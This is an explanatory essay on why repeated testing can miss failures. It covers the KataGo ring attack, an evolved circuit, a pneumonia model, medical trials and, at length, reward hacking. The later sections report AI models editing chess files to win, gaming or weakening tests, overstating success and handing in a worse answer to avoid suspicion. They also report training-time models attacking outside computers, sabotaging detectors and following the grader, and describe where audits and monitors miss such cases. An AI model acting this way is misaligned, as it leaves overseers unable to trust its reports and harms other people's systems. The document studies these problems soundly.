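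Go ends when both players pass, and the first attack got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the rules for computer play. The attacker won 99.9% of games against a KataGo that played without searching ahead, after using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. When the researchers then prevented KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a much deeper fault. The attacker places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, more than it needs to beat any human. When KataGo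 searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 games out of 50.

The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team studied its games, learned the trick and used it without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

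Suppose KataGo had played 30,000 games against professionals in 2021 and won them all. The rule of three would have correctly put its chance of losing to such an opponent below 1 in 10,000. Another million games against professionals would not have revealed the ring, because professionals did not try to create it. The games would have supported the claim that KataGo beats its usual opponents, but a single weak player who knew about the ring refuted the claim that it beats everyone.

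### Three attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023 the original attacker could not win any of 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version, even though KataGo now searched 4,096 positions per move.

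*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence at a later stage, along with two others. One alternated nine times between training an attacker to beat the program and training the program to beat the attacker. The other used a different type of neural network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make it bad at judging large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

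| Defence | Positions the defender searched per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
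| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Four of the five attacks used rings of various shapes. People see little difference between these four and can defend against all of them about equally easily, but a program that had learned to handle one kind often failed against another. In the remaining attack, shown in the top row of the table, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from taking anything back.

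The defences did make attacks take more effort. The separately trained attacker in the third row won 81% of games with less than 5% of the defender's computing, but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work from the institute FAR.AI, reports that one attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% as KataGo searched more. A developer can therefore say how much effort attackers have put in without success, which is useful even though it doesn't rule out a successful attack.

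In August 2026, the KataGo training project began switching to transformer networks because they are stronger and more efficient. The vision transformer's losses give no reason to expect this change alone to remove the weakness. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator includes circular groups among the things that are still hard for Go programs.

The best human player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, also beat KataGo in July 2026, by ordinary means. He won a three-game match 2–1, taking the last game by eleven and a half points, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But he started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and that his best approach was to avoid fights and protect his lead.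 Two wins in three games are consistent with any win rate from about 9% to 99%, so the match is weak evidence of how strong he is with two stones. By contrast, the researcher who knew about the ring could give KataGo a nine-stone advantage and still win.

### A circuit that worked on one chip

Conditions can change even without an opponent. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used trial and error to design an electronic circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one (1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second), using a chip whose connections a computer could rewire. The computer began with 50 random designs, loaded each into a corner of the chip, played it the tones and scored its output. It then combined the best designs, altered them slightly and tested the results. After thousands of rounds, it had a circuit that told the tones apart perfectly.

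The circuit used only 100 of the chip's cells and had no clock to measure time, though engineers would normally have considered one essential. Thompson found a few cells with no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he fixed them in one state. The design apparently relied on physical effects in that piece of silicon that chip designers normally try to keep from affecting their circuits.

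Thompson's final circuit worked less well when he loaded it into another part of the chip. It was reliable only over a range of about 10°C, roughly the range in the laboratory while the computer was testing designs. The computer had never selected circuits for working in other places or at other temperatures. If Thompson had run the final circuit a million more times in the same corner of the same chip, he would have learned that it was extremely reliable there, but not whether it would work on another chip.

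Thompson did not need to understand the circuit to improve the test, although understanding it would have shown him what it depended on. In later work, he and Paul Layzell scored each design on several chips at different temperatures, and evolution produced a circuit that worked on all of them. Testers can cover any condition they think of varying, but they need luck or some idea of how the circuit works to cover the others.

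### The patients who seemed safe

In the pneumonia case, the hidden condition was the doctors' own behaviour. In the 1990s researchers used hospital records to train several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The plan was to treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but nobody could read what they had learned. Another program produced rules in plain language, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma have a *lower* risk of dying.

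Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, explains in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that patients with asthma got care sooner and were treated more aggressively, which worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death therefore fit the records, but it would have been dangerous to use it to decide whom to send home.

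More testing on the records would not have helped, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, and that 15% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% will look accurate on any number of new records from the same hospital, because 5% of those patients do die. If the hospital then sends asthma patients home because of the prediction, three times as many will die. The hospital needed to know how many would die under the treatment it was considering, but its records only covered the treatment they were already getting.

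The researchers judged the neural network too risky to use on patients and chose a simpler statistical model. In the talk slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) points out that the network had probably learned the same thing about asthma. They could have removed that one pattern, but he worried about other bad patterns that the rules had not revealed.

Doctors could also have found the problem without reading any model, by randomly assigning patients rated low-risk to home care or hospital and comparing deaths. Such a trial would have tested the decision itself, but it would have put asthma patients in danger, which is a strong reason to look inside the model before starting.

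### Why medicine relies on trials

Medicine has long experience in judging treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribe metformin and lithium without knowing exactly how either works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood since the middle of the twentieth century. Regulators prefer to know how a drug works, but they will approve it without that knowledge if trials show that it helps more than it harms.

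In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the new treatment, so the two groups tend to be alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. This removes the problem with the pneumonia records, where the patients who got the most care differed from the others to begin with.

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) uses this history to defend opaque AI models against critics who say that doctors fail in their duty if they follow a recommendation nobody can explain. London replies that doctors often make opaque decisions already, and that medical knowledge of causes is so incomplete that an explanation can matter less than the ability to produce good results and check them.

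The history of heart drugs supports him. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs to make the heartbeat regular. The causal reasoning was clear, and the drugs had the intended effect on the heartbeat. Then the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, and 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. Doctors had relied on their understanding, and it took a count of deaths to show that the drugs were killing patients.

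### AI in breast screening

An AI method has now passed a trial of this kind. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly divided about 106,000 Swedish women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each breast X-ray, as usual. In the other, an AI program determined whether one or two radiologists read each X-ray and helped them find suspicious areas (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

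The researchers then counted the cancers diagnosed before the women's next screening. These *interval cancers* include tumours that the radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that were not there at the screening. Screening found 80.5% of all the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, a difference that chance would rarely produce. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Earlier results from the trial, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, showed that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less to read.

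The result for interval cancers was less certain. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women against 93. That is 12% fewer, but with such small numbers the true effect could be anywhere from about 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues could therefore say that AI was no worse by the standard they had set in advance, but not that it reduced interval cancers. Interval cancers are so rare that even 106,000 women were too few to show a reduction.

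This is good evidence for using the method in Swedish screening, and nobody needed to understand how the program weighs the details of an X-ray. But some of the extra cancers may be slow ones that would never have harmed the patient, and the trial did not measure deaths. It tested an AI program together with radiologists, so it does not support removing the radiologists. A hospital with different X-ray machines or a new version of the software would also have to check whether the results still apply, as Thompson did when he moved his circuit.

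### The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions and instead use *interpretable* ones, whose reasoning they can read directly. She rejects the assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial model that some American courts used to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again. Its formula is secret, and it can use more than a hundred pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues found three short rules that did about as well. They predict an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences.

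With rules like these, a defendant can see that a clerk has typed the wrong number of offences and can show that the mistake changed the result. In a model with a hundred secret inputs, such a mistake may go unnoticed. Rudin also objects to keeping a black box and adding a simple explanation afterwards. If the explanation always agreed with the model, people could use the explanation alone, but otherwise it is sometimes wrong and the reader can't tell when.

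London's argument applies where the opaque method does better, as with lithium. It doesn't refute Rudin's where a readable model is equally accurate, because a court then has nothing to gain from the secret one. X-rays are a harder case for Rudin than criminal records, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, although her group has also built image models that compare parts of a picture with known examples.

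A readable model can also be worth a small loss of accuracy. Doctors who can see why a model gives its advice may be better at noticing when to ignore it, and patients benefit from the doctor's final decision, not from the model's score. A trial can test this by comparing doctors who use the readable model with doctors who use the more accurate, less readable one.

But a readable model protects people only if someone recognises the bad rule. Doctors caught the asthma rule because they already knew it was wrong. A rule that was new and true might have looked just as absurd to them, as AlphaGo's fifth-line stone did to Go professionals, and they would have needed a trial to find out whether it was right.

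### Stopping in time

A trial does as much harm as its failures do. Testers can limit the harm by starting small and stopping when something goes wrong, if they find out soon enough. The expected number of failures before they can react is the failure rate times the number of uses per day times the delay in days. Suppose a strategy fails once in 1,000 uses and people use it 1,000 times a day. About one person is harmed before anybody knows if failures show within a day, and about 730 people if failures take two years to show.

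The rule of three also shows how many failures the next stage of a gradual release could bring. After *n* uses without a failure, the failure rate may still be 3/*n*. Whatever *n* was, a next stage ten times as large could therefore bring 30 failures without contradicting the earlier results, and one twice as large could bring six. Small steps are safer but take longer when harm shows late. Going from 1,000 uses to a million takes three tenfold steps or about ten doublings. With a two-year wait before each step, the tenfold steps would take six years and the doublings about twenty.

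People who can't wait for the result they care about often use an early sign instead. In the Swedish trial, the number of cancers found at screening was available well before the number of interval cancers, and both supported the same conclusion. In the heart trial, the early sign was a regular heartbeat, which turned out to be misleading.

Part of Christiano's research on AI safety focuses on cases where waiting does little harm. In *Low stakes alignment* he calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions. An AI system can then learn while people use it, as they check a sample of its decisions and use the mistakes to train it further. If conditions change, it will do badly for a while and then improve. A short bad spell does no serious damage, so only its average performance over time matters. Christiano wanted to separate the question of what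 to reward an AI for from that of how to prevent a rare disaster. He does not suggest that all decisions are low-stakes.

The stakes were low when KataGo lost to the ring attack. Each loss meant one lost game of Go and gave the developer another position to train on, so nobody had to prove in advance that no such attack existed. If a program with the same kind of weakness controlled a power grid, its operators could not wait for a successful attack and then train on it.

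A decision that looks low-stakes can also be high-stakes if many copies of a system make it at the same time. One delivery van that brakes for no reason is a nuisance. If 100,000 vans run the same software and a change of date makes them all brake in the same minute, the harm is done before anyone can use the first failure as a warning. The vans' millions of earlier trips would not count as independent trials of this failure, because none of them took place on that date.

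Some harms appear too late for the first users to warn later ones. From about 1940, doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston studied eight young women with a very rare cancer and found that the mothers of seven had taken the drug while pregnant with them. A trial of any size that followed the mothers only until birth would have missed this harm, because it appeared in the daughters fifteen or twenty years later. Stopping the drug then could not help the children of the millions of women who had already taken it.

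Other plans can be tried only once. For example, biologists can engineer a gene that spreads through a whole wild population of mosquitoes, and they may be unable to remove it after its release. One successful release would rule out only failure rates above 95%, and the biologists have to decide whether to release the gene before they have even that evidence. They can test the mosquitoes in cages and simulate the spread on a computer. They then need other reasons to think that a cage is enough like a forest, because more cage trials can't show that.

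## Finding out whether the measure was gamed

Counting failures works only if the testers can recognise them. Anyone can see that a van has braked for no reason, but many results come as a score, such as points in a game, a share of tests passed or a rating from a judge. An *outcome measure* is the score or test that stands in for the result people want. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on that measure in ways its designers did not want. The name comes from reinforcement learning, which trains programs by making actions that lead to a high number, the reward, more likely.

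Running more trials does not reveal that a strategy is gaming its measure. If such a strategy went through 30,000 trials with no recorded failures, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1 in 10,000. That bound would be correct for failures as measured, but it might be useless for judging whether the strategy achieves what the measure was meant to track.

### How a high score can mislead

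OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the program learned from the points. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players did on average. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) presents this as a case of a badly specified reward.

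Designers give points along the way because a program rewarded only at the finish may never get there by chance. DeepMind (2020) notes that such points can change which strategy is best unless they have a particular form. In that form, the boat gains points for getting closer to the finish and loses the same number for going back, so a full circle earns nothing.

The points in CoastRunners left out something people wanted, but a measure can also fail because the judge sees only appearances. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by having people watch pairs of short video clips and pick the better one. The robots learned to produce the kind of clip people preferred. One robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to be holding the ball. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*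 (Rogero, 2026) includes this among the early examples of reward hacking. The researchers then added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

In the third kind of case, the program changes the scoring itself. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several AI models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%, by changing the game's files to give itself a winning position.

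Chess defines winning exactly, and the final position was won. But no sequence of legal moves had led to it, so a referee who replayed the game from the first move would have rejected the result. The boat needed a different measure, the robot's judges needed a better view, and the chess test needed files that the player could not change.

Designing a measure more carefully can remove many loopholes, but rarely all of them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a mathematical paper from 2022, calls a measure and a goal *unhackable* if no change of strategy can raise the score on the measure while worsening performance on the goal. An invented boat race shows how hard this condition is to meet.

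| Strategy | Value to the boat's owner | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Sail half the course | 5 | 6 |
| Finish | 10 | 10 |

The points rank these three strategies correctly. But a strategy may also involve chance. Suppose the boat finishes 55% of the time and otherwise stays at the start, so that its value and its points both average 5.5. If it switches to always sailing half the course, its points rise to 6 but its value falls to 5.

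*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that when strategies can mix their choices freely, a reversal like this is possible unless the measure or the goal is the same for every strategy, or the two agree on every comparison. If designers limit the program to a finite list of strategies, some useful measures don't allow such a reversal.

### Searching harder finds more exploits

The theorem shows that loopholes exist, but not whether a search will find them. That depends largely on how many candidates the search tries. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 candidate programs gets the top score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer. The chance that a batch of *n* candidates contains at least one such program is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

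| Candidates in the batch | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

A team that asks for ten programs and keeps the highest-scoring one will rarely encounter the flaw in its scorer, and may conclude that the scorer works. If the team later asks for 10,000, the same scorer will almost certainly give the top score to a program that exploits the flaw.

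Now suppose the task is so hard that only 1 candidate in 100,000 earns a top score honestly. A million candidates will then contain about 1,000 exploits and 10 honest top scores. Although the scorer is wrong about only 0.1% of the candidates, about 99% of the top scores come from exploits. On an easy task where 1 candidate in 10 succeeds honestly, the same flaw would produce only one exploit for every 100 honest successes. Gaming is therefore most likely to spoil the results on the hardest tasks, where people have the most reason to want a superhuman strategy.

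Training can have the same effect as a large batch. If 1 attempt in 1,000 is an exploit and each round of training doubles the odds of an exploit, about half of all attempts will be exploits after ten rounds.

### How often models game their tests

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 gamed the score in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, gaming was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 did it in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have gamed RE-Bench more because it could read the whole scoring program there, or because the tasks were harder.

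Unlike the boat, o3 apparently could tell what its users wanted. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. Simple instructions had little effect. On one task, o3 planned to game the score in 80% of 20 runs, and the figure was still 80% when METR asked it not to cheat. When METR told it that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, the figure was 70%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. METR paid people for high scores on its tasks and knew of only one case of a person gaming a score in a similar way, but people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

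Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the instructions, so that a model could not pass honestly. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. They told the model to follow the instructions, so any pass was gaming.

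GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software, when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short programming-contest problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9%. To check the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers had confirmed that the original correct solution failed the altered tests.

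Zhong and colleagues got better results from instructions than METR did. GPT-5 gamed 92% of contest problems with contradictory tests under loose instructions, but only 1% when told to stop and explain any faulty test. A similar change in instructions made much less difference on the SWE-bench tasks. Letting the model end those tasks by asking for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

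These tasks are artificial, and a model might behave better when an honest solution exists. But *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports that models also exploited the scoring on realistic tasks where they had to make software faster. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

The problem has continued with newer models. Rogero cites METR's June 2026 finding that GPT-5.6 Sol gamed its software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. He also cites an August study by Transluce, which found that nearly 2% of the real coding sessions it examined contained flagrant or highly consequential cases of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work.

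Studies disagree on whether more capable models game more. In Rogero's survey, one 2026 benchmark found less gaming among stronger models, while other studies found more in some model families. Gaming can be hard to produce on purpose. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit produced less gaming than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained tend not to carry the behaviour from one problem to another.

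### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A program can fall short of what people want without gaming the measure. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. It passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, and none was ready to use.

Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. One of them still had a fault in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so the model's work could still have saved time. The model had not seen the tests, so it could not have written code specially to pass them. The flawed work passed because the tests did not cover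 everything the projects required.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger comparison. Four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without knowing who had written them. Even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

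METR measured that inconsistency by mixing in human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR scored the models relative to that rate, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they had one attempt and human programmers normally revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different now. A buyer who wants to know how much usable code a model writes should still ask for the acceptance rate as well as the test score.

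### Hidden tests

The simplest protection is to keep some tests secret. In the prime-number example, a program written to pass one visible test about 7 would fail a hidden test that uses 7 correctly. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful gaming, but also made models worse at ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting models read but not edit the tests restored their performance on ordinary tasks, though some still wrote code that treated the test cases specially.

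A common compromise is to show some tests and keep others hidden for the final score. If a program does much better on the visible tests, it is probably fitted to them. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* used real tasks hidden from AI agents to make this kind of comparison across thousands of runs in which the agents repeatedly improved a piece of code.

The hidden tests must also cover the cases people care about. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model keeps rewriting programs and a scorer picks the best. The researchers asked for the smallest set of rectangular tiles that covers a square grid except for one cell in each row and column. The program had to work for grids of every size, but they scored it only on grids whose side length is a perfect square,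 such as 36 by 36. One program was optimal at all of those sizes and unreliable at others. Hidden tests at other perfect squares, such as 49 and 64, would have missed this, but tests at sizes such as 50 and 60 could have found it.

Hidden tests can't detect a copied answer, because a correct copy passes them. Rogero reports that in June 2026 the software company Cursor had an AI model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a harder version of SWE-bench. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer instead of working one out. The code was correct, which was enough for a user who only wanted the fix, but the score was weak evidence of how the model would do on a problem that nobody had solved.

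Tests do not always stay hidden, either. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had used its early submissions on one task to find out what the hidden tests contained. A model may also have seen a published test during training. Baker (2026) notes in *Passing tests are not enough* that OpenAI gave this as one reason why SWE-bench Verified, the version METR's maintainers had reviewed, no longer measured progress well.

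### A second, independent measure

A second measure helps most if it works differently from the first. A camera on the other side of the simulated hand would have shown the gap between the hand and the ball. When METR manually reviewed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions, it noticed missing documentation that no test had checked for.

The million candidates in the earlier example included 1,000 exploits and 10 honest top scores, so only about 1% of the winners were honest. If hidden tests catch 90% of the exploits, 100 remain. If a second measure independently catches 90% of those, 10 remain, and half of the winners are honest. That is a large improvement, but still a poor basis for trusting a winner.

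If both measures tend to miss the same exploits, the second might catch only half of the 100, and five out of six winners would then still be exploits. Two aircraft programs have the same problem when they fail on the same difficult inputs. Two sets of tests by the same programmer, or two AI judges trained in the same way, may catch fewer exploits than two independent checks would.

The team also has to keep the second measure out of the search. If they use it to choose between thousands of candidates, the search will start to find candidates that exploit its flaws too. It works best as a final check, used rarely.

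### Auditing a sample

People can also examine how the programs achieved a sample of their results. A random sample has to be fairly large. If 0.7% of runs involve gaming, as METR found for o3 on its software tasks, an audit of 100 runs has about a 50% chance of finding none, even if the auditors recognise every case. By the rule of three, they need to check about 300 runs and find no gaming to show that the rate is below 1%. If they recognise only half the cases, they need about 600.

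In the search example, auditors should start with the top scorers. Only 1 candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, but 100 out of 101 top scorers are, so the first one they examine will almost certainly reveal the flaw.

METR compared two ways of choosing which runs to examine. One selected unusually high scores, and the other used an AI model to look for signs of cheating. Among runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two cases turned up with both methods. The AI model found two more, and selecting high scores turned up one that the model had missed.

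The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many cases there were, just as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The high scores revealed three cases, including two of the four that the AI model found, which suggests that checking high scores finds about half of all cases. If so, there were about six in total, of which METR found five. The numbers are tiny, and the estimate will be too low if both methods miss the same subtle cases.

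AI reviewers can examine far more runs than people can, but they miss more gaming when the work is complicated. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, AI reviewers caught 86–89% of gaming on the contest problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

Human auditors have a similar difficulty. METR notes that it can take specialist knowledge to tell a clever improvement from a brittle trick. An auditor who examined AlphaGo's moves 37 and 79 without knowing what followed might have flagged move 37, which was good, and passed move 79, which was a mistake. If a strategy is beyond the experts, human auditors can still find altered files or copied answers, but they may not be able to judge the strategy itself.

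### Results that are too good to be true

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could write routines for graphics chips that ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Other people could not reproduce the results. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its system had found a flaw in the scoring program. In some cases, the flaw let the routines avoid the check for correct answers.

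A simple calculation can expose some claims like this. Suppose a routine has to read 8 gigabytes of data and the chip can read at most 2,000 gigabytes a second. Then no correct routine can finish in less than 4 milliseconds. If the reported time were 1 millisecond, even someone who couldn't read the code would know that something was wrong with the routine or the measurement.

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a repaired version of a Stanford benchmark for such routines, includes a guideline for checking whether a claimed speed makes sense. It also lists common ways of gaming the earlier version. For example, a routine that did nothing could pass because of how the scorer reused the chip's memory.

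This method misses any exploit that produces a believable score. In the example above, a faulty routine that reported 5 milliseconds would attract no attention. METR could not use high scores as a warning on many of its software tasks, because the only possible results were pass and fail. A model may also avoid suspicion deliberately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained access to the correct answers without permission, and it handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

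Some results that look too good to be true are real. The factorisation of RSA-896 was surprising, but one multiplication confirmed it was correct. A surprising score is a reason to check further, but it isn't enough to reject a result.

### Repairing the scorer

When people find an exploit, they can change the scorer to block it. Georgiev and colleagues did this repeatedly while using AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system found loopholes in the scoring instead of real solutions.

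One problem was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The scorer treated two distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners almost on top of each other, so the scorer counted their unequal distances as equal. Exact arithmetic closes this loophole because it detects even the smallest difference.

Another problem was to find the largest sofa that can get round the corners of a corridor. If a scorer checks the sofa's position only at separate moments, it can miss the sofa passing through a wall in between. The researchers therefore counted only the parts they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this stricter scorer, AlphaEvolve still found a three-dimensional sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the best earlier candidate they considered.

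An unreliable scorer can even lead a search away from the right answer. In a logic puzzle, cheap language models played guards who lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules. AlphaEvolve found questions that should have won $110 every time, but they averaged only $83 because the guards gave muddled answers. After many changes of wording, AlphaEvolve told a guard to drop its role and tell the truth, which earned the full $110. The researchers' scorer had ranked a solution that broke the puzzle's rules above the correct one.

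*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, explains that when the scorer is correct, the programs that propose answers can work in any way, because the scorer accepts only answers that meet its conditions. Mathematicians still have to make sure that those conditions express the problem they mean, as they do with the formal statement of a theorem in Lean.

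A scorer is much harder to make exact when the program being tested can act on the computer around it. Rogero describes how the developers of the Qwen models blocked some of the commands that their AI agents used to find answers online, and the agents tried other commands. OpenAI had a more serious failure in the summer of 2026. During training, its models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, and OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. OpenAI repaired the flaws and continued the training, but within days the models had found another way to exploit the system. Soon afterwards they attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

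A repair removes only the flaw that people know about. In the search example, suppose a team fixes the flaw exploited by 1 candidate in 1,000 but misses another exploited by 1 in 10,000. A million new candidates will contain about 100 exploits and 10 honest top scores, so about 10 out of 11 winners will still be exploits. The team therefore has to repeat the search and the audit after each repair.

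Developers could instead punish a model whenever a reviewer catches it gaming. METR warns that this also rewards gaming that the reviewer can't detect, and recommends using the reviewer to find flaws in the scorer and then fixing them. If blatant cases disappear after such punishment, the model may have become honest or more careful to hide its gaming, and developers can't tell which from the drop in detected cases.

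### What a model learns from a flawed scorer

After repairing a scorer, a team can throw away the programs that exploited the old one, but a model that learned from the old scorer may keep what it learned and apply it elsewhere. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to game programming tests, then trained it on real tasks whose scoring they knew it could exploit. As the model learned to game those tasks, it also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, though nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the program in 12% of cases.

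Further training on human ratings removed the bad behaviour from ordinary conversations but not from more complex tasks. Testers who had only talked to the model would have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that gaming the tests was allowed. It still gamed them, but the behaviour spread much less to other situations, probably because the model no longer learned to associate a high score with breaking the rules. Rogero adds that nobody understands very well why this works, and that later research has found gaps in it.

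Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether training makes a model follow its *grader*, the program that scores its answers. This is hard to test because a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about the grader and the developers.

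They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the opposite. Both then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table gives the results for two stages in the training of o3.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
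|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers also gave the models beliefs about harmless matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader increased during training, while their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed little. To test the method, the researchers trained other models to please one of these parties. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

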